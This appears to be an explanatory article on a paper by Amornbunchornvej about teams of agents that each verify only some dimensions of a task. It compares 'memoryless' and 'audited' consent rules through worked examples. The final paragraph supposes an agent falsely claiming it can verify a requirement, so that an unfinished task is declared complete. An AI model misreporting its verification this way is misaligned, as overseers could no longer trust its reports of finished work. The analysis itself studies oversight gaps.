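Different agents can verify different requirements, so no agent needs to understand the whole result. But Amornbunchornvej proved that if a requirement depends on a dimension that no agent can represent, the team can never validly declare the task complete. For example, if a house must be free of radon and nobody on the team can detect radon, the team cannot know that it has succeeded, even if the house has none.

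Agents also have to consent to the steps that need their participation. In the model, an agent consents if it can represent a large enough share of a change, measured as

|*P*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*|<sup>2</sup> / |*v*|<sup>2</sup>

where *v* is the change. Under memoryless consent, *v* is the next step alone. Under audited consent, *v* is the total change since the start.

Neither rule is stricter in every case. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can represent only horizontal movement and Bob only vertical movement. Both require a share of 80%, and the goal is to move one unit to the right. Alice's only move goes right but drifts upwards at 20 degrees, and Bob's only move is straight down. At the start, Bob sees nothing to do. After Alice moves, he sees that the vertical position is wrong and corrects it.

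Memoryless consent allows this plan because Alice can represent 88% of her step and Bob can represent all of his, but audited consent blocks it because the total change after Bob's step is purely horizontal and Bob can represent none of it.

In another example, Alice moves one unit to the right, and then both agents must take part in a step 0.3 units upwards. Under memoryless consent, Alice refuses because she can represent none of the upward step. Under audited consent, she agrees because she can represent about 92% of the total change. Bob can represent only 8% of it, but he requires only 5%.

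Memoryless consent also doesn't limit how far a hidden change can build up. If Alice keeps agreeing to steps at 20 degrees, after 100 units of movement she has helped cause a vertical shift of 34 units that she cannot represent. Audited consent would limit such a shift in general, but it applies only to steps that need the agent's participation, so the others can still change the result afterwards.

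Amornbunchornvej assumes that the agents are truthful, have the same goal and know which dimensions each other agent can represent. Agents that are strangers to each other would have to establish all this first. If an agent falsely claimed it could verify a requirement, and no other agent was qualified to check, the team might declare an unfinished task complete.
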